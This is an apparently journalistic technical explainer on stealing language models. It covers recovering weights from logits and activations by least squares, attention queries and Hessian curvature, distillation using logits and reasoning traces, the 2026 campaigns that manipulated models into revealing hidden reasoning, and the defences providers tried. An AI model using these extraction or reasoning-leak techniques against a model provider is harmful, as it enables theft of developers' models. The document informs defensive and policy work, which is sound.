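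An attacker needs more logits per prompt than the model's width, so a provider could use **rate limits** to cap the number of biased queries on any one prompt. Carlini's group point out that a cap set just below what the attack needs would reveal the width. They add that the provider would have to store every customer's prompts and pool those records across accounts, because an attacker can open many accounts. This would create a privacy risk for other customers.

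**Faking a larger width** has little effect on customers. The provider adds extra columns to the output matrix and feeds them random numbers, scaled so that they barely change the predictions but look real in the singular values. Carlini's group made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. This hides the width, but the real columns still contribute to every output. An attacker might also separate the real columns from the fake ones by sending the same prompt repeatedly, because if nothing else varies, any differences between the replies come from the fake columns.

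**Changing the architecture** would remove the weakness. A provider could replace the final matrix with two, with a nonlinearity between them and a middle layer larger than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the second matrix alone would have over 10 billion weights, more than all of LLaMA 7B. Finlayson's group mention other designs that avoid the problem and perform well, but a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

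**Detecting suspicious queries** leaves the interface unchanged. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested a detector that examines queries in batches of 1,500. It converts each query into a vector that represents its meaning, and raises an alarm if the batch as a whole differs too much from normal traffic. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of innocent batches. It caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries, 94 per cent of batches with 10 per cent attack queries, and 59 per cent of batches with 5 per cent.

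Liu and colleagues tested their detector on queries meant to copy a model's behaviour, which often look like ordinary questions. Logit recovery should be easier to spot because the attacker sends the same prompt thousands of times with different biases. But the detector analyses only the text of a query, not the biases, and nobody has shown how well it handles this case. An attacker who knew about the detector could also mix in harmless traffic, though hiding tens of millions of queries this way would be expensive.

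On an ordinary API, removing the logit bias would have been enough to block the $4 attack, without changing the model. Restricting the logit bias does not protect a developer that gives an auditor complete logits, because the auditor doesn't need it to reconstruct them. Adding noise, faking the model's width or changing its architecture could still help, because these change the logits themselves.

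### What OpenAI's API returns in late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main interfaces, still listed both settings, with a bias of between −100 and 100 and up to 20 logprobs per position. If the two worked together as they did in early 2024, 20 logprobs would reveal 19 logits per query instead of 4. OpenAI does not state in the entries for the two settings whether the returned logprobs still reflect the bias, and it warns on the page that support varies between models.

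OpenAI's strongest models no longer return logprobs. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove logprobs from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Developers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which suggests that those two can still return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Sol and the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, always reason, so they return none. The same instruction covers temperature, which controls how random the output is. Carlini and colleagues had named temperature as another possible source of leaks. The instruction doesn't mention logit bias.

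OpenAI gives no reason for the rule, and preventing extraction may not be the main one. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer noted that none of the company's reasoning models had offered logprobs since the first, o1-preview. Another participant wanted them back, or at least some other way to score the model's confidence.

OpenAI's API has not always behaved as documented. *Create a model response*, the reference page for the newer interface, lists logprobs as an optional extra. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers who tested this in 2026 reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five logprobs per position. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one, but gave a server error when asked for two or more. A later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 succeeded. Only a few customers ran these tests, and the errors look more like faults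 than policy.

One older model, gpt-5-chat-latest, accepted a logit bias but refused to return logprobs, according to a customer's test in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. Carlini's group had proposed this arrangement, which in principle still allows the slower method, at 3.7 queries per logit. OpenAI later announced that it would shut the model down in July 2026.

These findings apply only to OpenAI, and other providers may differ. Sun and colleagues state that most language-model APIs now return nothing but text.

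### Later attacks

No published attack since 2024 appears to have recovered parameters from a commercial language model, though the best evidence for this is indirect. In an August 2026 paper on another subject, Sun and colleagues reviewed earlier extraction research and gave only one example of someone recovering a production language model's weights, the work of Carlini's group. Their review could easily have missed something, and people who steal weights for profit have no reason to publish. The paper also describes LLM-FIN, an attack that identifies a model's family from its memory use, but this requires monitoring the device that runs the model, such as a phone.

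OpenAI is also retiring the models used in the 2024 experiments. It plans to shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which Carlini's group attacked, on 28 September 2026. The version that Finlayson's group measured is due to be shut down on 23 October.

Researchers have meanwhile turned to copying models' behavior. All the attacks on proprietary language models that Sun and colleagues compare do this, including attacks on GPT-3.5 and their own on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method trains a model to grade other models' answers as the target model would, using only the text of the target's replies, so withdrawing logprobs and the logit bias would not prevent it.

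## How much do logits and reasoning traces help a rival copy a model?

A rival can copy a model's abilities without its weights, usually by distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces the method to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team found that a small classifier could learn from the labels a larger model produced. Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the teacher-student idea in 2015. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face distilled Google's BERT into a language model 40 per cent smaller that achieved 97 per cent of BERT's performance. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and as late as October 2024 OpenAI encouraged customers to distil its leading models through its API.

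LawAI notes that distillation traditionally often meant training a student model on the teacher model's probabilities. People who copy closed models today mostly have to use text, because most APIs return nothing else. An auditor with complete logits could compute those probabilities, which are richer training data than text, so the strength of the developer's objection depends partly on how much richer they are.

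### Training on probabilities

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" again, with the three-token vocabulary and a teacher whose logits are 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 1 for "the". The teacher's probabilities, p, are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A student that has learned nothing gives all three tokens the same logit, so its probabilities, q, are 0.333 each. A common training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

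KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i),

which is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Here it is about 0.66.

The gradient of this loss with respect to each of the student's logits is q_i − p_i, which gives −0.533 for "Paris", 0.216 for "Lyon" and 0.317 for "the". Training moves the logits against the gradient, so the student's score for "Paris" rises and the other two fall, with "the" falling further than "Lyon". Training repeats this calculation at every position in every training text.

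A rival who sees only text gets one sampled token, most likely "Paris". The student then trains as if the teacher's probability for "Paris" were 1, and the gradient becomes −0.667, 0.333 and 0.333. This lowers the student's scores for "Lyon" and "the" equally, although the teacher's probability for "Lyon" is seven times its probability for "the".

The two gradients agree when averaged over many samples, so a rival can make up for the noise in text by collecting more of it. To estimate the teacher's probability for "the" to within about 10 per cent, the rival would have to send this one prompt about 6,200 times, whereas a single reply with full logprobs contains the exact figure. But a student trains on many different prompts, and what it learns from one carries over to others, so in practice text requires far fewer extra queries than 6,200 suggests.

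With LLaMA's vocabulary, a reply with full logits would contain 32,000 scores for each token of text. Only about 4,096 of them are independent, but a rival would still get thousands of useful numbers per token instead of only the token itself.

The loss weights each token by the teacher's probability for it, so unlikely tokens have little influence on training. Developers often correct for this with a temperature, T, which divides both models' logits before the softmax. With T = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and "the" counts for nearly six times as much as before. After training, the student goes back to T = 1. A rival can do the same with logprobs, since dividing them by 2 and normalising again gives the same probabilities. A rival with only text can't do this, because raising an API's temperature setting makes the server draw unlikely words more often, but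 still one at a time.

### Partial scores and mismatched vocabularies

An interface that returns only the top few logprobs falls between these cases. The rival can work out the total probability of the missing tokens but not how it is divided among them. If the interface returns only "Paris" and "Lyon" and the rival rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, they become 0.881 and 0.119, and the student learns that missing tokens such as "the" never occur. The rival can avoid that mistake by treating all the missing tokens as a single "other" outcome. When the top tokens hold nearly all the probability, 20 logprobs should provide most of the benefit of full logits at T = 1. They provide less of it at higher temperatures, where the missing tokens matter more.

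Matching scores token by token also requires the two models to share a vocabulary. Suppose the student has no token for "Paris" and writes "Par" followed by "is". Its probability for "Par" then corresponds to the sum of the teacher's probabilities for every token that begins with those letters, such as "Parma" and "Parliament". Its probability for "is" depends on how that sum is divided among those tokens. A rival can compare the models at points where both have finished the same stretch of text, but this takes extra computation and loses some detail. A rival training a student from scratch could instead adopt the teacher's vocabulary, if it is known. Training on the teacher's text avoids the problem, because the student's tokeniser can split that text into its own tokens.

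In theory, logits can help much more than the three-token example suggests. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites a proof by Liu and Moitra (2025) that an algorithm can learn any language model in polynomial time from conditional queries if the model's table of probabilities has low rank. In such a query, the learner chooses the beginning of a text and the model continues it. The later proof for models whose table of logits has low rank needs the logits themselves, since the task can be intractable with sampled text alone. Neither proof shows how much an ordinary student would gain from logits, since ordinary distillation doesn't try to guarantee a faithful copy of every possible model.

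A direct test of how much logits help would train the same student model three times on the same prompts, once on text, once on the top logprobs and once on full logits. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of copying a model at equal query budgets, but all six use only text, so the benchmark doesn't measure what logits would add. It does reflect the position of most real copiers, who also have only text to work with.

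### What reasoning traces add

A reasoning trace can be much better training data than an answer alone. A student model trained only on answers has to learn to get from 17 × 24 to 408 in one step. A trace might work out 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. The student can imitate each of these easier steps and gets a training signal for each. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes this kind of reasoning as one of the most urgent routes for unauthorised copying. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show their models' full reasoning, and OpenAI gives customers summaries instead.

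OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how well hiding a model's exact reasoning traces protects it from being copied. The study tested how much additional cybersecurity ability those traces would transfer to a student model. Every run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student trained on what users normally see: final answers, reasoning summaries and the model's exchanges with tools. In the other condition, it had the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

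According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the teacher's work came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. After a first round of fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries. After further training, it stayed ahead only when given the most computation OpenAI tested. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better.

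OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI still took the results to suggest that hiding reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack abilities. This is a fair reading for well-funded rivals, who can afford the most computation and are probably the ones OpenAI worries about most. For other rivals, the study suggests that the visible outputs are already good training data, and that exact traces give an early advantage that further training can erase. OpenAI ran the study on its own models and has an interest in the result, though the finding that summaries sometimes did better does not obviously serve that interest.

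### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Developer accused | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use and vision |
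| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive queries |

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that exchanges on this scale would contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. By comparison, the open model Olmo 3 had a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens, which its developers could have built in a similar way. Full logits for 150 to 400 billion tokens would fill roughly 10 to 26 petabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 32,000 and two bytes per score, so even a rival who could get them would probably keep only the top few for each token.

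Some of this text had uses other than direct imitation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would let Claude serve as the reward model in reinforcement learning, where the student model tries its own answers and learns from the scores. DeepSeek also asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. A student model can learn from such an explanation even if it doesn't match the hidden trace. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct the hidden traces. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

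Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three developers with high confidence, based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. This evidence concerns who sent the requests and doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. Interconnects points out that using another model's outputs in a training pipeline is difficult, and that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running an even larger campaign, with 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts, but Techzine warns that the campaign did not necessarily succeed.

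The second major account, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt in July to extract the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that activity began at a low level on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. It says the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to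 train Kimi AI?* adds that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts.

Business Today also raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. The July campaign's busiest days came more than a week after the release, so requests from those days cannot have helped train the released version. They could have helped train a later one, and earlier copying remains possible.

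Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the American companies' claims.

In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk published a way to recover hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the encrypted copies of the reasoning that these companies send to customers. The researchers had warned the companies before publishing, and the same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the report.

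The researchers also tested whether open-weight models had learned from such reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, they gave each model 90 questions and the first few words of a closed model's reasoning. Kimi K3's continuations in particular resembled the originals, which came from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to the Claude model. This test provides better evidence than a count of accounts because it examines a finished model's output. But the researchers say that it "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 might, for example, have picked up the style from Claude or GPT text that other people had published.

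According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic also accuses Moonshot, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, and of turning stored records of Claude's hidden reasoning back into readable traces.

### Making outputs harder to learn from

A provider can try to return text that is useful to a reader but bad for a student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this by changing how the server draws each token. The server uses a stand-in student to estimate how much harm, Δ_i, each possible token would do to a model trained on it. It then draws tokens with probabilities proportional to

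e^(z_i + λΔ_i),

where z_i is the token's ordinary logit and λ sets the strength of the defence.

If the extra term λΔ_i is 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for the other two tokens, the probability of "Lyon" rises from 0.117 to 0.265, while the others fall from 0.867 to 0.721 and from 0.016 to 0.013. The server then answers "Lyon" more than twice as often, which harms the customer as well as the student. A long reasoning trace gives the defence better opportunities to change the text, because at many points the choice between two wordings barely affects the final answer. The defence protects only the sampled text, so a student could still train on the original logits if an interface also returned them.

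*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting reasoning traces after the teacher model has produced them. This can make a trace less useful for training, or add a watermark, a hidden pattern that the provider can later look for in a suspected copy. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it could help the provider prove that someone copied the model.

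Rivals can adapt to all of these defences. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the problem as a contest in which the teacher must stay useful to customers while the student gives extra weight to the most valuable examples. A defence that works only against a student that gives every reply equal weight may do little to stop a competent rival.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested ten defences against several methods of copying a model. Three detect suspicious queries, including the batch detector that Liu, Guo and Dong had tested earlier. Three, including antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting, are meant to make the outputs less useful as training data. Three embed a signal that a copy should inherit, and the last checks whether a finished model derives from the original. The victim was the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the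 student was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The defences worked better against some attacks than others. To hide the theft, an attacker can try to remove an embedded signal by paraphrasing the teacher's replies, or translating them into French and back, before training on them. Liu and colleagues found that weakening the signal this way can also make the copy less capable and less faithful.

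Most of these tests used only 1,000 queries, and the largest used 10,000. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February involved 16 million exchanges. A rival working at that scale could discard a large share of the replies as spoiled and still have plenty left.

Secretly altering outputs can also mislead auditors. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with hidden safeguards that changed its answers when Anthropic suspected distillation. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers objected because the hidden changes could distort evaluations. Anthropic apologised and said it would instead visibly route suspected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Visible safeguards may be easier for copiers to probe, but they let evaluators tell which model produced an answer.

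Both companies have since concentrated on protecting hidden reasoning. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. The average success rate was 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OKDIARIO reports a fall from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent for reasoning from the current request. Six models carried out the attacks and adapted to the system's responses, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, although OpenAI chose the attackers.

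Anthropic claimed on 12 October that copiers were extracting 90 to 99 per cent fewer reasoning tokens in real traffic, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic restricted how reasoning traces can move between conversations and accounts, trained two classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It says the safeguards wrongly flag fewer than one request in a thousand.

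KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic made this measurement itself, on its own platform, and that copiers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will work against new techniques. The defences already cause problems for honest customers. Some developers have had to change their software, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests, which can include legitimate ones blocked by mistake.

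The 90 to 99 per cent also refers only to reasoning tokens. Copiers can still collect ordinary answers, sometimes without querying the model themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations, held through legitimate accounts. A provider would have trouble detecting this, because the original requests came from real customers. Such logs would contain roughly what OpenAI gave its baseline student, which outperformed the student given the exact traces when less than the maximum computation was used.

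## Can a model's weights be computed from its activations?

Distillation gives a rival a new model that behaves like the original, but activations might let the rival recover the original weights, because they record the inputs and outputs of each weight matrix. The rival can also work out the model's architecture from its activations just by counting.

Suppose Llama 3 70B, another of Meta's open models, were closed, and an auditor could record every activation for a single token. The auditor would see the residual stream as a list of 8,192 numbers, the model's width, for each of the 80 blocks. Each block would also produce 64 queries of 128 numbers, one for each attention head (a head is one of several copies of the attention step that a block runs side by side). It would produce only eight keys and eight values, because groups of heads share them. The auditor would also find two lists of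 28,672 numbers in each FFN that the model multiplies together, so the FFN must use three matrices. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, these lengths determine the size of every matrix, and the total is about 70.6 billion parameters.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router scores every expert for each token and picks a few to process it. Anyone who can read the router's output can tell how many experts the model has and how many work on each token. Over many prompts, the router's choices also show which experts handle which kinds of text.

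Counting the entries in a model's final hidden state gives its width more reliably than estimating it from logits. Carlini and colleagues found 757 dimensions in the logits of GPT-2 Small, whose final hidden state has 768 entries.

### Solving for a matrix

The easiest weights to recover are those in a matrix whose inputs and outputs are both visible. Suppose a secret matrix W turns two numbers into two others, and an observer records what happens to two tokens:

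x = (1, 2) gives y = (4, 6)

x = (3, 1) gives y = (7, 3).

If the first row of W is (a, b), the first entries of the outputs give a + 2b = 4 and 3a + b = 7, so a = 2 and b = 1. The second entries give the second row, (0, 3), in the same way. The observer needed to see the inputs but not to choose them, provided that they weren't multiples of each other.

For a larger matrix, the observer places the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y, so that Y = WX. If there are as many independent inputs as x has entries, then W = YX⁻¹. If there are more, the observer can use least squares, which finds the W with the smallest total squared error:

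W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

This recovers W itself, without the unknown change of coordinates left by logit-only access. Someone who can see the inputs and outputs of every matrix can also combine the recovered matrices directly, because all the activations are in the model's own coordinates.

The first FFN matrix in a block of Llama 3 70B has 28,672 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 235 million weights, which take up 470 MB at 16 bits each. Its input has 8,192 entries, so in principle 8,192 token positions are enough to recover it. At each position the observer records 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs, for about 604 MB in total.

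Each output number supplies one equation, so the observer must read at least as many output numbers as there are weights. Here, 8,192 positions with 28,672 outputs each give 235 million numbers, which equals the number of weights. No method can avoid this minimum unless the weights follow a pattern it can exploit. Strictly, the minimum applies to bits, so an observer needs only a quarter as much information to determine weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16.

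The same calculation works for every matrix in the block.

| Matrices in one block | Weights | Token positions needed | Activations to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 84 million | 8,192 | 0.30 GB |
| Attention output | 67 million | 8,192 | 0.27 GB |
| First two FFN matrices | 470 million | 8,192 | 1.07 GB |
| Last FFN matrix | 235 million | 28,672 | 2.11 GB |

The last FFN matrix needs more positions because its input is longer. Every token passes through every block, so in theory the same 28,672 tokens are enough for all the matrices in all 80 blocks. That is roughly 20,000 words of text, so limiting the number of prompts would give a developer almost no protection. The recorded activations would be much easier to notice, since they would take up about 300 GB, compared with 137 GB for the weights. An auditor who could run code next to the model could compute the weights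 there and export only those, but they would still take up 137 GB, so limits on the data that leaves the developer's servers matter.

All of this assumes an interface that returns the numbers on both sides of each matrix. An interface might instead return the FFN's longer list only after the nonlinearity. With ReLU, the zeros give no equations, but the positive entries are unchanged, so the observer just needs more tokens. With GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, each positive output still corresponds to exactly one input, which the observer can compute. Llama's design is harder to work with if the interface returns only the product of the two long lists, because the observer can't separate them and so has no linear equations for the first two matrices. The last matrix is as easy to recover as before.

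### Rounding and uneven data

The observer in the toy example read exact numbers and had inputs that pointed in quite different directions. Suppose instead that the inputs were (1, 2) and (1.01, 2). The first row of W, (2, 1), turns them into 4 and 4.02. If the interface rounds to one decimal place, the observer reads 4.0 both times and concludes that the row is (0, 2), so a rounding error of 0.02 makes the first weight wrong by 2.

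With more tokens, the rounding errors partly cancel out. If they are independent, the error in the recovered weights along any one direction is roughly

σ / (s√N),

where σ is the typical rounding error, s measures how much the inputs vary in that direction, and N is the number of tokens. If the inputs vary a hundred times less in one direction than in another, the observer needs 10,000 times as many tokens to measure both equally well.

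Real activations are uneven in this way, including the final hidden states of GPT-2 Small. An observer using ordinary prompts would have trouble recovering weights that act only along the weakest directions. But those weights have little effect on how the model responds to ordinary prompts, so a rival could get them wrong and still have a good copy. The observer could also add code, rare languages and random tokens to the prompts to make the activations vary more.

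Mixture-of-experts models need more text, because each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. If a model used 8 of its 128 experts for each token, each expert would receive an average of one token in 16. Collecting 8,192 tokens for each expert would take at least 131,000 tokens, and more for experts that the router rarely selects.

Nobody seems to have published how many extra tokens a large language model would require in practice, although anyone with an open model could measure it.

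### A private layer on a public model

The closest published test had a much smaller target. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) attacked a common kind of text classifier, in which a company adds one private layer to a public language model such as Google's BERT. BERT turns a sentence into a vector, and the private layer turns that vector into a score for each class. An attacker who sends a sentence to the classifier can also run it through their own copy of BERT, and so knows the private layer's input without access to the company's activations.

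If y is BERT's vector, the private layer computes Ay + b. For a vector of length n, the attacker needs n + 1 queries, including one for b. The researchers proved that random vectors are almost certain to be independent, but they used more queries than the minimum and solved by least squares to limit rounding errors. The classifiers returned log probabilities instead of raw scores, so the attacker could find only the differences between the rows of A, but these are enough to reproduce every probability.

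When the company had left BERT unchanged, the copies matched the original on every validation input. Copying took about 768 queries for a classifier that sorted sentences into positive and negative, and 1,536 for one with three classes. The queries could be ordinary sentences, so a provider would have trouble telling the attackers from real customers.

The attack worked less well when the company had also fine-tuned BERT, because the public version no longer gave the exact inputs to the private layer. On the two-class task, agreement was 10 per cent below that of ordinary distillation, although the attack used only 1,821 queries and distillation used 67,349. On the three-class task, the attack performed poorly. The researchers got better results by first distilling a copy and then solving for its last layer, improving agreement by up to 4 per cent over distillation alone.

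An auditor who could read the classifier's own final activations would not have this problem, because those are the private layer's true inputs no matter how much the company has fine-tuned the rest of the model. But with three classes, the private layer has only about 2,300 parameters, while BERT has about 110 million.

Knowing the public part of a model does not always help a copier. *Gecko* (2026) describes an image classifier with a public encoder and a one-layer private head. Copiers who reused the encoder did not consistently do better than those who retrained a whole substitute, and they did worse from 200 queries onward. But the copiers trained substitutes rather than solving equations, so this result provides little evidence about least squares.

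### When only the residual stream is visible

An interface could return the residual stream between blocks and nothing else. That is enough for many audit techniques, such as training a small classifier to detect when the model is representing a particular concept. The observer then knows the stream x before a block and after it. The difference between them is

Attention(norm(x)) + FFN(norm(x + Attention(norm(x)))).

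In Llama 3 70B, this expression contains about 856 million unknown weights, many of them inside a softmax or a SiLU. Collecting enough data is easy, since 104,000 tokens supply as many output numbers as the block has weights. But least squares can't solve for the weights, because the outputs are not weighted sums of them. The same difficulty stopped Carlini's group at the last layer.

The observer can still train a substitute for each block to turn the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs, which amounts to distilling the model one block at a time. The recordings are much better training data than text because they provide 8,192 target values per token for each block, and the observer could train all 80 blocks separately. The substitutes would have different weights from the originals, and small errors in early blocks could grow as they passed through later ones. It is unclear how much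 cheaper this would be than ordinary distillation for a model of this size.

Recovering a model can take a lot of training even for an attacker who already has weights from every part of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which many participants run a model together and each holds only a few blocks. A participant could leave and rejoin until they had collected every block. To guard against this, neighbouring participants regularly multiply the weights on one side of their boundary by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse. The two matrices cancel out, so the model works as before, but blocks collected at different times no longer fit together. After 10,000 such changes, the predictions of two models with about 500 million and 1 billion parameters were almost identical to those of the original models. An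 attacker who joined mismatched blocks and repaired them by further training needed at least 60 per cent of the tokens required to train the model from scratch.

That attacker had genuine weights for every block and lacked only the matrices that translate between them. Given activations recorded on both sides of a mismatch for the same prompts, the attacker could in principle have computed each matrix by least squares from a few thousand tokens. Activations can therefore greatly reduce the training a rival needs if only a single matrix is missing, but an observer who sees only the residual stream is missing whole blocks.

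### Choosing the inputs to attention

With write access, an observer can choose inputs that simplify the equations. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) worked out how to do this for a single attention head. They combined the query and key matrices into one matrix, W, which is used to score how relevant one token is to another. They also simplified the head's output to a single number per token, x·v, where v is a secret vector.

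If the observer sends only one vector x, the head has no other token to attend to, so it returns x·v. The observer can recover all of v by sending d suitable vectors, where d is the width.

If the observer sends two vectors, the head returns a mixture of their two values. The first value's share of the mixture, α, depends only on t, the difference between the two vectors' scores. The formula relating α to t is the logistic regression formula that Tramèr's group inverted in 2016. The observer already knows v, so the output reveals α and therefore t. With well-chosen vectors, t is a weighted sum of the entries in one column of W, so each query gives one linear equation. Recovering all of W takes d² queries, or about 67 million for a width d of 8,192.

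Real heads are much narrower than the model, typically with 128 numbers per query and key, so W has a rank of at most 128. A matrix of this size and rank has only about 2.1 million free numbers. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that the number of queries then grows in proportion to the head size times the width. That product is about a million here, but the actual number of queries also depends on a constant they don't specify. Low rank like this can let an attacker read far fewer outputs than the matrix has entries.

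The method also extends to a one-layer transformer with an FFN. Reversing the sign of every input vector leaves the attention pattern unchanged, and ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, so subtracting one output from the other removes the FFN's nonlinearity. The observer can then recover the attention weights as before, but needs a separate algorithm for the FFN. The attention method tolerates small errors in the outputs, though this tolerance shrinks as the width grows.

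The proofs don't cover attention with several heads, which real models use. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that different weights can then produce identical outputs. For example, if all the heads in a layer have the same W, nobody can tell how the output is divided among them. A trained model is unlikely to have identical heads, so this example rules out a guarantee for every possible model but doesn't rule out an attack on a particular one. A more practical obstacle is that the output is a sum over several heads, so the observer can't read off α for any one of them. If an interface returned each head's output separately, the observer could treat the heads one at a time.

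### Recovering a feed-forward network from its curvature

In the remaining case, the observer can set an FFN's input and read its output, but can't see the longer list in the middle. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested an attack of this kind in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. They tried to recover the first matrix of an FFN with two matrices and a GELU or SiLU between them.

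Each entry in the longer list, called a hidden unit, depends on the input only through one weighted sum, w·x + b, where w is a row of the first matrix. The unit doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to w, and it follows the smooth curve of the GELU or SiLU when the input moves along w. The curvature of the FFN's output therefore depends on the directions of these rows.

For any one output number, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, describes this curvature. It equals

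c₁w₁w₁ᵀ + c₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …,

with one term for each hidden unit. The numbers c₁, c₂ and so on differ between outputs, but the rows w₁, w₂ and so on do not.

Suppose there are two hidden units, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). One output might have c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, which gives a Hessian with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). Another might have c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, which gives rows (4, 3) and (3, 3). Many pairs of directions could produce either Hessian alone, but only (1, 0) and (1, 1) can produce both. The attack works the same way with many more directions, using a computer to search for the set that best fits all the Hessians. It wouldn't work on a ReLU network, because that consists of flat pieces with no curvature, but other attacks exploit the edges between those pieces.

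The attacker estimates the second derivatives by taking small steps. Along one axis, with a step of size h, the estimate is

(s(x + h) − 2s(x) + s(x − h)) / h²,

where s is the output. This takes one query at the centre and two for each axis. Each pair of axes takes another four, which brings the total to 2d² + 1.

Hasan and Vassilev attacked small image classifiers with four blocks, a width of 64 and 128 hidden units per FFN. At this width, the formula gives 8,193 queries. Every reply contains all 64 outputs, so the attacker can compute as many mixtures of the outputs' Hessians as needed without further queries. The table shows how closely the recovered directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

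| Hessians used | Average alignment, GELU | Average alignment, SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Four Hessians contain fewer independent numbers than there are unknowns, so the attack could not succeed. The search found directions that closely reproduced those four Hessians, but they were the wrong directions. Five Hessians contain enough independent numbers in principle, but the results became reliable only with 16.

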